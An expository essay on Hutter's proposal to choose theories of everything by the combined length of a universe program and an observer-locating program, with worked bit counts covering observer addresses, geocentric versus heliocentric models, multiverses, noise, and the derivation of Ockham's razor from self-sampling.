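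For example, a tiny universe might consist of eight lamps, numbered 1 to 8. At each tick of a clock, $q$ prints one bit per lamp, in order. The bit is 1 if the lamp's number divides the number of the tick, and 0 otherwise. The first four ticks give 10000000, 11000000, 10100000 and 11010000. An observer who has recorded 001001 must be watching lamp 3, so $s$ is "copy the third bit of every eight". Specifying one of eight lamps takes 3 bits, and $q$ and $s$ together then predict 0, 0, 1 for the next three ticks. Without $s$, $q$ doesn't determine the observer's next bit, because at tick 7 lamps 1 and 7 are lit and the other six are dark.

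We can join any pair into a single program by adding a fixed instruction to run $q$, pass its output to $s$ and print the result. Conversely, any program that prints the observer's data can serve as $q$, with an $s$ that copies its input. The smallest possible total length of $q$ and $s$ is therefore the length of the shortest program whose output begins with the observer's data, to within a constant and the few bits that mark where $q$ ends.

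*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) derives a similar result for probabilities. One random program prints a sequence of *mind-states*, which are detailed snapshots of a brain, and a second random program picks a position in it. The probability of finding a given mind-state at that position is within a constant factor of the probability that a single random program prints that mind-state and nothing else.

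So Hutter's rule adds no new preference to Solomonoff's theory, at least if we apply that theory directly to one observer's data. The rule is useful because it makes physicists count bits they normally leave out when they call a theory simple.

The rule also does little to determine how the bits are divided between the two programs. An observer program can do any calculation, so it could contain all of physics and ignore the string it receives. Every pair therefore has an alternative with a trivial $q$ and a total length greater by at most a constant. Hutter suggests that one might try to argue for an objective reality if the best pair has a non-trivial $q$. That would be weak evidence, since a constant number of bits could determine whether the laws of physics end up in $q$ or in $s$.

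### The address of one person

Hutter estimates the cost of observer localization by numbering things. A universe program determines when each star forms, so we can sort the stars by age and give each a number. He takes $10^{11} \times 10^{11}$ stars at present and triples this to allow for earlier generations. We then pick one of eight planets and one of seven billion people:

$$\log_2(3 \times 10^{22}) \approx 75, \qquad \log_2 8 = 3, \qquad \log_2(7 \times 10^9) \approx 33.$$

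The whole address takes 75 + 3 + 33 = 111 bits, or about 14 bytes.

To estimate the length of the universe program, Hutter imagines writing down the standard model with gravity. The equations fit on one line, and with the constants they fill a page. Defining the symbols takes a second page, and the underlying mathematics, such as sets and real numbers, takes a third. A computer program that uses all this to simulate the universe might take ten pages, or about 20,000 bytes. Hutter guesses that the shortest program might be only a tenth as long. He calls these figures a quick rule of thumb and ignores several known difficulties, including the likely inconsistency of the axioms. The universe program is then between 16,000 and 160,000 bits long, so the 111-bit address adds between 0.07 and 0.7 per cent to its length.

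However, 111 bits are too few. One small omission is the date, which $s$ needs because seven billion counts only the people alive in 2010. Numbering everyone who has ever lived, roughly 100 billion people, takes 37 bits instead of 33. A larger omission is a program that can find stars, without which "star number 5,000" is meaningless, since the output of $q$ records only unlabelled particles or fields. A star recognizer might look for large balls of gas with fusion at the centre, which already takes a fair amount of code, and a program that recognizes people would be much longer.

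Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, expects the instructions for finding a mind in the history of the universe to consist largely of information for recognizing one. Picking the right mind from those the program recognizes takes few bits by comparison, because the length of an identification number grows only with the logarithm of the number of minds. Hutter's 111 bits cover only the identification number.

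Coordinates avoid the need to recognize anything. Hutter mentions them as an alternative that takes more bits, though still very few, and the arithmetic supports him. The visible universe is about $8.8 \times 10^{26}$ metres across and $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. To specify a place to the nearest metre and a time to the nearest second, we need

$$3 \times \log_2(8.8 \times 10^{26}) + \log_2(4.4 \times 10^{17}) \approx 3 \times 90 + 59 = 329 \text{ bits}.$$

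Numbering is shorter than using coordinates only if the recognizers for stars, planets and people together take fewer than about 220 bits, or 27 bytes, which is hard to believe. Making the coordinates precise to the Planck length and the Planck time, the smallest scales physicists usually consider, raises the total only to about 820 bits. If the universe is ten times wider than the part we can see, the address grows by ten bits.

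Coordinates alone are not enough to locate the observer. The Earth travels about 30 kilometres around the Sun every second, so a second later the same coordinates no longer point to the observer. The program $s$ also needs a rule for following the observer, perhaps "keep to this connected lump of matter", and a decoder that turns the particles at that place into the bits the observer receives. Leuenberger's 2017 paper renames Hutter's idea "observation localisation and extraction" because the particle-level description of a brain is highly redundant and $s$ has to extract the relevant part.

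Nobody knows how long the decoder is. For a digital camera it has to include the layout of the sensor and the file format, and for a person, something about how nerves carry signals. It could easily be longer than 329 bits, and conceivably longer than the laws of physics. The uncertainty matters less when we compare two theories of the same particles, because both need nearly the same decoder and its length cancels.

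The figures also assume a single history. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity*, an online explainer, considers a multiverse that develops deterministically from the laws of physics. A short program could print the whole multiverse, but printing the Earth alone would take a huge number of extra bits to locate it. If each chance event splits the universe, an address has to include the outcomes that lead to our branch, so the bits that specify the noise move from the description of the universe to the address.

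An address of a few hundred bits is still tiny compared with an observer's data. A camera that records a million bits a second for 40 years produces about $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ bits, and a theory that accounts for even a billionth of those bits saves over a million bits.

### When a longer observer program is worth its cost

Hutter applies the rule to the old dispute about the solar system. He takes as data all the astronomical tables available in 1600 and ignores everything else. A geocentric universe program $q^G$ gives the positions of the planets more or less as an astronomer on the Earth sees them, so its observer program $s^G$ is simple. A heliocentric program $q^H$ gives their positions around the Sun, and $s^H$ has to convert these into directions as seen from the Earth. If both models fit the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one is better if and only if

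$$\text{Length}(q^G) - \text{Length}(q^H) > \text{Length}(s^H) - \text{Length}(s^G).$$

In words, the simpler universe program has to save more bits than the change of coordinates adds.

A simplified count, which treats all orbits as circles in one plane and ignores the small corrections that both models needed, shows where the saving could come from. In the geocentric model, each of the five planets known in 1600 rides on a small circle whose centre moves along a larger one. Each circle has a speed and a starting position, and the ratio of their sizes is a fifth number. The Sun also needs a speed and a starting position, so the model needs 5 × 5 + 2 = 27 numbers. In the heliocentric model, each of these planets needs an orbital size, a speed and a starting position. The Earth needs only a speed and a starting position, because the size of its orbit can serve as the unit of length. That makes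 5 × 3 + 2 = 17 numbers.

The heliocentric program stores ten fewer numbers, which saves 150 bits at 15 bits each. If the change of coordinates takes 60 bits, the heliocentric program is 90 bits shorter overall. The geocentric program stores those ten numbers as duplicates. One of its two circles for each planet only reproduces the Earth's yearly motion, so it describes that motion six times.

However, a defender of the geocentric model could remove the repetition. In Tycho Brahe's system, published in 1588, the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. This model needs the same 17 numbers. It finds where a planet appears in the sky by adding the Sun's position relative to the Earth to the planet's position relative to the Sun, which is the same calculation as the heliocentric change of coordinates. Moving this calculation from $s$ to $q$ leaves the total practically unchanged.

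So on the tables of 1600, Hutter's rule ranks Copernicus's system above Ptolemy's but nearly level with Brahe's. That seems right for those data, since planetary positions alone could not distinguish Copernicus's system from Brahe's. Newton's laws later did, because a model with the Earth at rest would have needed extra rules to match them.

Hutter adds that the geocentric model should also be penalized for the positions it gets wrong, which makes the heliocentric model clearly better. The next section covers this penalty.

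### All computable universes in one string

A single program can generate the *universal multiverse*, which contains the output of every program. Hutter lists all programs in order of length, starting with the empty one, and writes the output of each on its own row. He then reads the grid along its diagonals, reversing direction after each one. The numbers below give the order in which he reads the bits.

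| Program | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 13 | … |
| 00 | 7 | 14 | … | … |

The result is one string $\check u$ in which every bit of every universe has a definite place. For example, the third bit of the universe of program 0 is the ninth bit of $\check u$. Listing the whole first row before starting the second would not work, because the first row may never end.

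Many programs also stop printing, and a machine that waited for the next bit from one of them would never reach the others. Hutter therefore starts with a blank in every position of a program's output and lets the program replace each blank once, with a 0 or a 1. When an observer program needs a bit that is still blank, the machine resumes the paired universe program and runs it until the bit appears. If the bit never appears, the observer's data have a gap, and Hutter discards the pair if the gap falls within the data already recorded.

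Let $\check q$ be the program that generates $\check u$. It is short and contains no physics. To make it predict anything, we have to supply an address, and Hutter builds one from an ordinary complete theory $(q, s)$. The new observer program is $\check s = rqs$, where $r$ is a fixed set of instructions that uses $q$ to find the right row of the grid and then applies $s$ to that row. The output is exactly the same as before, and the cost is

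$$\text{Length}(\check q) + \text{Length}(\check s) = \text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s) + \text{a constant}.$$

The constant is the combined length of $\check q$ and $r$, and it does not depend on which theory we started from. Suppose it is 1,000 bits. If physicists find a complete theory of 20,000 bits, the multiverse version is 21,000 bits long, and if they find one of 15,000 bits, it is 16,000 bits long.

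The multiverse version predicts exactly as well as the ordinary theory. An extra 1,000 bits is a small difference in file size, but if we convert program lengths into probabilities, it means odds of $2^{1000}$ to 1 against the multiverse version.

Any short program could also replace $\check q$ with only a constant overhead, because the observer program can ignore its input and run $q$ and $s$ itself. For example, the binary numbers in a row would do if we calculated the address instead of writing it out. The universal multiverse is different because its address has to contain $q$ to name a row, so the address itself shows that the physics has moved from the universe program to the observer program.

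The table below compares the main candidates. It uses Hutter's range for the standard model, the coordinate address, the assumed 1,000 bits for the multiverse and the camera's 40 years of footage. It leaves out chance events and the decoder, whose length we call $D$.

| Theory | Universe program $q$ | Observer program $s$ | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the footage stored in $s$ | Nothing | The footage | $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ |
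| Binary numbers in a row, with the address written out | One line of code | The whole history of the universe, then 329 bits and $D$ | Far more than $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Standard model with gravity | 16,000 to 160,000 bits | 329 bits and $D$ | 16,000 to 160,000, plus $D$ |
| String theory | About the same, once it includes the compactification | 329 bits and $D$ | About the same |
| Universal multiverse | A few hundred bits | The program for our universe, then 329 bits and $D$ | 1,000 more than the ordinary theory |

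### Which comparisons depend on the machine

All these lengths depend on the reference machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine can alter each length by up to a constant. For a theory of physics, that constant could be larger than the differences we want to measure.

Nielsen, Surlykke and Rugh, in *Seeking inspiration from the Standard Model in order to go beyond it*, give a very different figure for the standard model, about 200 bits, with about ten more for gravity. To find how much information in the model a deeper theory could still explain, they estimated the number of quantum field theories no more complicated than it and took the logarithm. They deliberately left out the general physics needed to understand the model, because explaining that to a layman or an alien would take a huge amount of text. They compare this to a simple, beautiful program in Pascal that "looks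 horribly complicated" in machine language.

Their reference machine in effect has quantum field theory built in. On such a machine the theory takes 210 bits, fewer than the coordinate address. Hutter's remark that localization takes few bits would then be false if he meant few compared with the laws of physics, though still true compared with the footage.

In *Occam's Razor as a formal basis for a physical theory*, Soklakov (2001) met the same difficulty when he tried to derive the laws of mechanics from a principle of simplicity. He points out that the standard results about complexity hold only up to error terms. These terms are negligible for long, irregular strings, but the laws of physics are short, so for them the error terms can be as large as the complexities themselves. He therefore restricts the reference machines, roughly by accepting a more complex machine only if it shortens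 programs by as much as it adds in complexity. But he notes that the complexity functions of individual machines can still look very different.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) avoids reference machines by defining the complexity of a message as the volume of the smallest physical machine that can emit it. This may help with messages in general, but it is an awkward way to choose between theories of physics. We need to know the laws of physics to work out which machines are possible, and two rival theories could give different answers.

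Some comparisons in the table still hold. Storing the footage takes $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ bits, and no ordinary change of programming language offsets a difference that large. Only a machine with the footage already built in could do so. The binary numbers with a written-out address fail by an even larger margin.

The length of an address also depends fairly little on the choice of machine. Every machine has only a few short addresses, so no machine could make the addresses of most of the $2^{329}$ combinations of place and time much shorter. A machine could have a short code for the Earth, but only if its designer built it in, and the addresses of most other places would be no shorter.

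The choice between the standard model and string theory could depend on the programming language used to measure their lengths. Hutter thinks working out which is shorter would take a major effort but would be worth it, as an objective way to decide between theories that make the same predictions so far. Yet his own estimate for the standard model varies by a factor of ten, and a programming language designed by string theorists would have different built-in operations from one designed by particle physicists. A theory that was 500 bits shorter in one language might well be 500 bits longer in another. A difference of 50,000 bits in every language physicists use would be more convincing.

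The choice of machine can even determine whether an ordinary theory or its multiverse version is shorter. The multiverse version could be shorter on a machine that generates the multiverse by default and requires a 2,000-bit code to run any single program. On any machine, though, the difference in length stays constant however long the ordinary theory is.

The heliocentric model's 90-bit advantage also depends on the machine, since a language with built-in epicycles could cancel it. But if the model also predicts positions more accurately, it saves bits with every new observation. At one bit per observation, 10,000 observations outweigh a 9,000-bit advantage that its rival has on some machine. An advantage that grows with the data eventually exceeds any fixed constant, but when two theories make identical predictions, the difference in their lengths stays fixed.

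### Hutter's five assumptions

Hutter lists what his construction takes for granted:

1. The observer's experience is a single sequence of bits, ordered in time.
2. An objective world exists that does not depend on any particular observer in it.
3. The world is computable, so some program prints its whole history.
4. The observer is a computable process within that world.
5. Chance selects the programs for the universe and the observer, which Hutter calls universal self-sampling.

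Leuenberger (2017) disputes the usual way of specifying the first assumption. Hutter suggests recording the signals in a person's sensory nerves. But if an injury damages someone's visual cortex, their experience changes even though the signals from their eyes stay the same. Leuenberger therefore replaces the nerve signals with a sequence of states of the whole brain. The formalism works equally well, but the decoder in $s$ must now extract brain states instead of nerve signals.

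*Law without law* (2017), by the physicist Markus Müller, does without the second assumption. Müller starts from the observer's state alone and postulates that universal induction determines the chances of what the observer sees next. He then proves that, in the long run, things appear to the observer as if there were an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. In his approach, an observer can expect to find the universe program, whereas Hutter assumes an objective world from the start. Since Hutter's rule does not firmly determine which bits belong to $q$, Müller's version may suit the mathematics better, though we would have to accept a much stranger starting point.

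The third assumption has met the most direct challenge. Hutter writes that assuming the world has some structure is as safe as assuming that classical logic is good for reasoning about it. In *Hutter's strong confidence in a computable universe*, a question posted to an online discussion group, fryolysis (2023) doubted that the assumption was so weak. The doubt seems justified, because a world could have plenty of structure even if no program could print its whole history.

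In a 2025 reply in the same discussion, Leuenberger distinguished a deterministic computable universe, which he considered quite a strong assumption, from one that follows a computable probability distribution. He also proposed assuming only that science is limited to computable models, and nothing about the universe itself. Another participant pointed to prediction with expert advice, in which a forecaster combines the predictions of a fixed group of experts. A simple weighted average does nearly as well as the best expert, without any assumption about nature. Under these suggestions, researchers can still compare computable theories by length, but they no longer claim that one of the theories is true.

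The fourth assumption adds little to the third if observers are physical systems that follow the same laws as everything else. Unlike the others, the fifth isn't needed to state or apply the selection rule, but Hutter needs it to argue that the shortest pair is also the most likely to predict correctly.

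## Initial conditions, constants and chance as part of the description

Hutter's estimate of 16,000 to 160,000 bits for the laws of physics covers the equations and the constants. The history of a universe also depends on how it began and, if some events are truly random, on their outcomes. Hutter lists five things a complete theory must specify: the initial conditions, the rule by which the state of the world changes, the observer's location, the random noise, and what the observer can perceive.

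Equations usually don't specify the initial conditions, the constants or the noise. We can write the missing values into the universe program. Or we can assume, as multiverse theories do, that every possible value occurs in some universe, and write the number that identifies our universe into the observer program.

Suppose the equations take 5,000 bits and leave one 40-bit setting undetermined. A universe program that includes the setting takes 5,040 bits. A loop that runs through all $2^{40}$ settings might take only 30 bits, so the universe program shrinks to 5,030 bits and the theory looks more elegant. But the observer program then needs 40 bits to pick out one of the $2^{40}$ universes, which brings the total to 5,070. If our setting happens to be forty zeros, a few bits are enough to specify it in either program.

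### One start or every start

A collection can be much simpler than its members. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, gives the example of the numbers between 0 and 1. A short program can generate all of them in order, digit by digit, but the digits of a typical number go on forever without a pattern, so no finite program describes it.

The same applies to initial conditions. Take a row of 100 lamps, each on or off, and a rule that changes them at each clock tick. An irregular start takes 100 bits to state. A program that runs the rule from every possible start is short, but picking out our start still takes a 100-bit number.

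In a classical universe, describing the initial conditions could take far more bits than describing the laws. Tegmark notes that in general relativity, specifying a single position takes three real numbers, each with infinitely many digits. Finite data require only finite accuracy, but that accuracy can be high. If small differences double every hour, each further hour of accurate forecasts takes one more bit for each number in the initial state.

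Tegmark uses quantum mechanics to avoid this added description length. He supposes that the universe began in a very symmetrical quantum state, which a short formula can describe. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevented the density of matter from being perfectly even, so this state was a *superposition* (quantum combination) of many slightly uneven arrangements. Gravity then enlarged the differences, because denser regions attract more matter. If the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, always holds, the present state of the universe combines arrangements in which the Earth formed here with others in which it formed a metre further north. An observer sees only one because large objects constantly interact with their surroundings, a process called *decoherence*.

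A short program can describe the whole combination of arrangements, since it needs only the initial state and the equation. Specifying any one arrangement of the stars takes an enormous number of bits. Tegmark calls those bits "information in the eyes of the beholder" and leaves them out when he concludes that the universe may contain almost no information. Hutter's rule counts them to the extent that they affect the observer's data. Tegmark's account therefore combines a very short program for the universe with a very long program for locating the observer.

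*Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a reply to Tegmark, disputes even the claim that the universe program is short. It argues that several physical processes, including black hole evaporation, count against a universe with so little information. Tegmark's argument requires the Schrödinger equation to hold without exception, so it would fail if evaporating black holes destroyed information. Such a loss of information would lengthen the universe program but add much less to the combined length of program and address, because random outcomes take about the same number of bits in either one.

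### How many digits a constant needs

The standard model's 20 or so constants are real numbers too, but no measurement yields endless digits. Hutter uses a standard result from statistics. If a model depends smoothly on its constants, $n$ observations justify an accuracy of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each constant costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n + \text{a bounded amount}$$

in bits. A million observations therefore cost about 10 bits per constant, or 200 bits for twenty. Four times as many observations add one bit to each constant.

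A coin shows why we should stop at that accuracy. Suppose exactly half of a million tosses came up heads. A theory that puts the chance of heads at 0.51 needs about 290 more bits to describe the results than one that puts it at 0.50. At 0.501 the excess is about 3 bits, and at 0.5001 it is about 0.03. Each decimal place takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits to state. Improving the accuracy from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore lengthens the theory by 3.3 bits and shortens the description of the results by about 286, but the next decimal place adds another 3.3 bits and removes less than 3.

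Without the smoothness condition, someone could interleave the digits of two constants, turning 0.12 and 0.34 into 0.1324, and claim that the model needs only one constant. The rule does not apply to the combined constant, because the model's predictions do not depend on it smoothly.

In string theory the compactification takes the place of the constants, and Hutter reckons that specifying it takes about as many bits as specifying them. A rough count suggests why. Suppose we know 20 constants to ten digits each, a total of 200 digits, or 664 bits. If the constants in string theory's solutions are spread evenly over the possible values, we can expect a solution to match ours only if there are about $10^{200}$ solutions. Picking one of them also takes 664 bits.

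### A table of errors

No existing theory predicts everything an observer sees, and most theories get some of their predictions slightly wrong. Hutter's remedy is to add a table $b$ of all the bits that the theory gets wrong or does not predict. The theory and the table together reproduce the data exactly, and the length to minimize becomes

$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(b) + \text{Length}(s).$$

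A theory of the planets does not predict where cars are, so a complete table would have to include their positions. But when we compare two theories of the planets, both tables contain the same bits about cars, so we can leave them out.

This supplies the missing penalty in the comparison of the geocentric and heliocentric models. Suppose the astronomical tables of 1600 contain 10,000 positions of 12 bits each. If a geocentric model gets the first 8 bits of each position right, its error table takes 40,000 bits. If a heliocentric model with Kepler's ellipses gets 9 right, its table takes 30,000. The 10,000 bits saved far exceed the 90 saved by the simpler orbits. Copernicus's own first model would not have saved these 10,000 bits. Einstein's theory of gravity likewise gets more bits of the planets' positions right than Newton's.

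Hutter also uses description length to argue for a single fundamental theory instead of several theories with separate domains. Two theories nearly always share some mathematics, and a joint program has to store it only once. If each theory takes 3,000 bits and 2,000 of them are common to both, the joint program takes 4,000. Where two theories disagree about the same phenomena, as the particle and wave accounts of atoms did, he wants a simple unification and rejects any scheme that assigns cases to one theory or the other "as one sees fit". His own measure does not support such a firm rejection. If the unified theory would be 500 bits longer than the two theories together, keeping both and adding a 50-bit instruction about when to use each gives a shorter description.

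### The price of chance

A theory with real chance does not determine the data, so Hutter replaces the two programs with probability distributions. $Q(u)$ is the probability of the universe $u$, and $S(o \mid u)$ is the probability that the observer sees $o$ in that universe. The theory then gives the data the probability

$$P(o) = \sum_u S(o \mid u)\,Q(u).$$

A code based on $P$ can store the actual data in about $|\log_2 P(o)|$ bits, so the total is

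$$\text{Length}(Q) + \text{Length}(S) + |\log_2 P(o)|.$$

The last term is the theory's log loss on everything the observer has seen. It is zero for a deterministic theory that fits the data and infinite for one that does not.

This term can replace the error table, and often takes fewer bits. Suppose a theory predicts a million bits and gets 10,000 of them wrong, at irregular positions. Listing those positions at 20 bits each takes 200,000 bits. If the theory instead gives each prediction a probability of 99 per cent, the term adds 0.0145 bits for each correct prediction and 6.64 for each wrong one, about 80,800 bits in total.

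If the data really do come from $P$, no other description is likely to be much shorter than the one based on $P$, because there are few short programs. So true noise adds its full code length wherever we put it in the description.

Hutter compares this total to *minimum description length*, a method statisticians use to choose between models. It selects the model that minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with the model's help. Suppose a graph has 100 points, with heights measured to 10 bits each. If a straight line leaves deviations that take 5 bits each, the line's two constants take about 7 bits and the deviations take 500. A polynomial with 100 coefficients can pass through every point, but its coefficients must contain all the information in the heights, about 1,000 bits, so the method selects the line. Statisticians usually fix a limited class of models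 and a code for them in advance, so they can calculate these lengths, whereas no algorithm can find the shortest program on a universal machine.

### The digits of π

Hutter illustrates the formula with a string of 29 bits, which *A Complete Theory of Everything* (2009), a preprint of his paper, gives as

$$11001001000011111101101010100.$$

One theory is that these digits are the results of fair coin tosses. Its distributions are very simple, but the last term is 29 bits. The other theory is that they are the binary digits of π, and they match the entry *Expansion of Pi in base 2 (or, binary expansion of Pi)* in OEIS, an online catalogue of number sequences. The last term is then zero, but the program is longer.

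Hutter concludes that π is the better theory once the string is long enough. How long depends on the program that prints the digits. The catalogue includes a Mathematica command that does this in 26 characters, or 208 bits. If the coin theory takes 10 bits, its total for Hutter's string is 39 bits, far less than π needs. The totals are equal at about 200 digits. At a thousand digits, the coin theory needs 1,010 bits, while π needs only a little over 208, because printing more digits adds just two characters to the command.

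Yet anyone who recognized the 29 digits would be sure that they came from π. Fair coin tosses would match them with a probability of only 1 in 537 million. The person is sure because they already know about π from school, and Hutter's data include everything the observer has learned. A theory of all those data already contains a program for π, so referring to that program to describe one more string may take 15 bits, compared with 29 for coin tosses.

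### One quantum world or many

Physicists generally treat quantum events as truly random, which adds a huge last term to every modern candidate for a theory of everything. Everett's many-worlds interpretation seems to avoid this term because nothing in it is random. Tegmark describes a physicist, Angélica, who prepares silver atoms so that each is equally likely to be measured as spin up or spin down. She writes 1 for up and 0 for down, so a million atoms give her a million bits.

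If each measurement makes the quantum state collapse to a single result, each one adds a bit to the information in the world. In the many-worlds interpretation, nothing collapses, so all $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible records exist, each with its own Angélica, and the quantum state as a whole stays as simple as before. But picking out one Angélica takes a million bits, the same million that a probabilistic theory has in its last term.

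The match is less automatic when the probabilities are unequal. If each atom has a 0.9 chance of being up, a million results take on average about 469,000 bits to describe, because a good code gives more likely records shorter codewords. If we numbered the branches, an address would still take a million bits. A many-worlds theory therefore needs a rule that gives shorter addresses to branches with more quantum weight. Everett argued that almost all observers would find the usual probabilities, and Tegmark notes that parts of this argument are still controversial. On length alone, the choice between the interpretations depends on which is shorter, the rule for collapse or the rule for weighting branches, and both are probably short.

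### When the total falls

Declaring every option real cannot by itself shorten the best description by more than a constant. A program that generates all the options, together with the index of ours, already describes ours, and a theory with a single universe can use the same description. Suppose string theory turned out to have only $10^{50}$ solutions and one of them matched all 200 digits of the constants. The index of that solution would take 166 bits, 498 fewer than the constants themselves. This would be strong evidence for string theory, because the probability of such a match by luck would be about $10^{-150}$. But a physicist who believed that only one solution was real would save the same 498 bits.

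The exchange does save bits on events the observer has not seen. If a universe contains 100 coin tosses and the observer has seen ten, a program that prints the actual history has to store all 100 results. If every history is real, the observer program needs to specify only the ten results. A probabilistic theory also needs ten bits, because $P(o)$ sums the probabilities of all histories that contain those ten results. A single-history program could be almost as short if it set the other 90 tosses to tails, but it would then predict tails for every one of them.

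The description would shrink by far the most if we found a pattern in what looks like chance, such as the one Schmidhuber expects in beta decay. He imagines a universe in which an algorithm calculates each state from the previous one plus noise, and a short pseudorandom generator supplies the noise. A finite program then prints the entire history. He argues that quantum physics does not rule this out for our universe, although the generator might have to connect distant events, such as the spins of two particles that were once close together.

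Suppose one bit in a thousand of the camera's 40 years of footage is quantum noise. That makes $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ bits, about eight million times Hutter's upper estimate for the laws of physics. A 1,000-bit program that generated this noise would replace nearly all of those bits and would also predict future noise. The evidence for such a program could be overwhelming. If decays were random, the probability that any program that short would reproduce a million recorded decays, at one bit each, would be below $2^{-998{,}000}$.

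Hutter suggests that it may be unscientific to believe in true randomness. That seems too strong while nobody has found a generator, because the mere possibility of one does not make any actual theory shorter. Schmidhuber warns that a generator could be hard to spot. For example, the second billion binary digits of π look random, and gaps in the data would hide the pattern further. The rule in 1, 2, 3, …, 100 is obvious, but much less so if only 7, 19, 54 and 57 remain.

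## Hutter's derivation of Ockham's razor from a random position among all computable universes

Hutter's selection rule picks the pair of programs with the smallest total length, so he needs a reason to think that shorter descriptions predict better. He counts Ockham's razor as correct if it selects the theory most likely to predict correctly, and he derives the razor's correctness from assumptions about where we are among all computable universes. He credits the result to Schmidhuber and adds an elementary proof that does not use Solomonoff's prior.

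### The premises

The proof makes three assumptions:

1. Every computable universe exists, as one row of the universal multiverse.
2. Before we have any data, we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to $L$ bits long. This is the *universal self-sampling assumption*.
3. We observe our whole universe from its first bit onwards, so the observer program $s$ only copies its input.

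Infinitely many programs cannot all have the same positive probability, so Hutter calculates with a fixed limit $L$ and then lets it grow.

The preference for short programs comes from bits that the machine never reads. The second assumption itself seems to favour *long* programs, as Hutter points out. About half of all programs up to $L$ bits have exactly $L$ bits, and 99.9 per cent have more than $L-10$.

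### Counting with unread bits

As in Hutter's earlier count of inputs, a program that makes the machine stop reading after $l$ bits has about $2^{L-l}$ extensions up to length $L$, and they all generate the same universe. (The exact number is just under twice this, but the factor of two cancels.)

Let $l$ be the length of the shortest program that fits our data. At least about $2^{L-l}$ programs then fit the data. By a theorem of algorithmic information theory the number is not much larger either, because if many long programs print the same string, some short program prints it too. The same count works for the data followed by a particular continuation. If the shortest program for both together has $l_n$ bits, the probability of that continuation is

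$$P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{data}) \approx \frac{2^{L-l_n}}{2^{L-l}} = 2^{-(l_n-l)}.$$

The result does not depend on $L$. The most likely continuation is the one with the smallest $l_n$, and Hutter concludes that we are most likely in a universe equivalent to the simplest one that fits our observations.

The toy machine used earlier to explain the universal prior is small enough for an exact count. It prints 1s forever if its input starts with 0, copies the rest of the input if it starts with 10, and prints a single 1 if it starts with 11. Suppose we have seen ten 1s, and count the programs of exactly 20 bits. (On a universal machine, counting one length or all lengths up to $L$ gives the same limit.)

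| Program starts with | Programs that fit ten 1s | Next bit is 1 | Next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 524,288 | 524,288 | 0 |
| 10 | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 524,544 | 524,416 | 128 |

The probability that the next bit is 0 is 128/524,544, or 1 in 4,098. The shortest program for ten 1s is the single bit 0, so $l = 1$. The shortest program for ten 1s and a 0 is the bits 10 followed by those eleven bits, so $l_n = 13$. The formula therefore gives $2^{-12}$, or 1 in 4,096, which is close to the exact value. With 30-bit programs, every number in the table is 1,024 times larger, so the probability is still 1 in 4,098.

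Hutter adds that the sampling need not be uniform. We could first draw a length from any distribution that falls more slowly than exponentially, and then draw a program of that length. For example, let the probability of drawing at least $l$ bits be $1/l$. The odds then favor a 5-bit program over an 8-bit program by 12.8 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 under uniform sampling. For programs of 100 and 103 bits, the odds are 8.24 to 1, so the change hardly matters for realistic lengths.

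### Why one shortest program is not enough

In a technical paragraph after the proof, Hutter warns that besides the $2^{L-l}$ programs equivalent to the shortest one, there are "nearly" as many that predict something totally different. He had studied this problem before in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2005), where he compared forecasts from the single shortest program with those from the weighted sum of all programs, and built a machine on which the two differ greatly.

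A small version of that machine reads four bits. The program 0000 prints 0s forever. Fourteen others each print some number of 0s, from none to thirteen, and then a 1. The last, 1111, switches to an ordinary universal machine, which we can ignore here. Suppose the true sequence is all 0s. At each of the first fourteen steps, one program that fits the sequence so far prints a 1 next, and it is as short as the program for endless 0s. The formula therefore gives each possible next bit a probability of about 1. A forecaster who picks one shortest program at each step could pick the wrong one every time and make fourteen errors.

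Counting all the programs avoids this. One program in fifteen predicts a 1 at the first step, one in fourteen at the second, and so on, up to one in two at the fourteenth. These probabilities add up to 2.3. If the machine reads 64 bits instead of four, the single-program forecaster can make $2^{64}-2$ errors on a string of 0s, while the weighted sum's probabilities of a 1 add up to only about 44. The machine is close to an ordinary one by the standard of the invariance theorem, because an ordinary program needs only 64 extra bits to run on it.

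The formula can also give the wrong probabilities for chance events. Program lengths are whole numbers, so $2^{-(l_n-l)}$ can only be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. If a coin lands heads with probability 3/8, the formula is always wrong by at least 1/8, however many tosses we have seen. The approximation (≈) may also be loose, because the known bound allows the number of programs that fit the data to exceed $2^{L-l}$ by a factor of about $l^2$, which is 10,000 for $l = 100$. Gács disproved Levin's conjecture that a constant factor is always enough.

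Hutter's remedy is to keep every program that fits the data and weight each by its length. This is Solomonoff's predictor, and as $L$ grows the exact counts give the universal prior $M$. The premises therefore support giving shorter programs more weight, which is a weaker conclusion than the maxim to take the simplest theory. Hutter does not claim that the shortest program fails on sequences that occur in practice, and a modest extra assumption about the data may be enough to justify using it.

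### Programs, rows and universes

The self-sampling assumption spreads probability evenly over programs, not over distinct universes. In the table above, all 524,288 programs that start with 0 generate the same universe, while the 256 copying programs generate 256 different ones. If we counted each distinct universe once, instead of once per program, 257 would fit ten 1s, and 128 of those continue with a 0. The probability of a 0 would then be 0.498, so we would have learned almost nothing from ten 1s in a row.

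A defender can reply that each program has its own row in the universal multiverse, so a universe with a short program occurs there more often. An observer placed in a random row would then more often be in a simple universe. This is the best reason for counting programs, and it makes use of the first premise. Someone who thinks that two identical universes are one universe will still reject the count.

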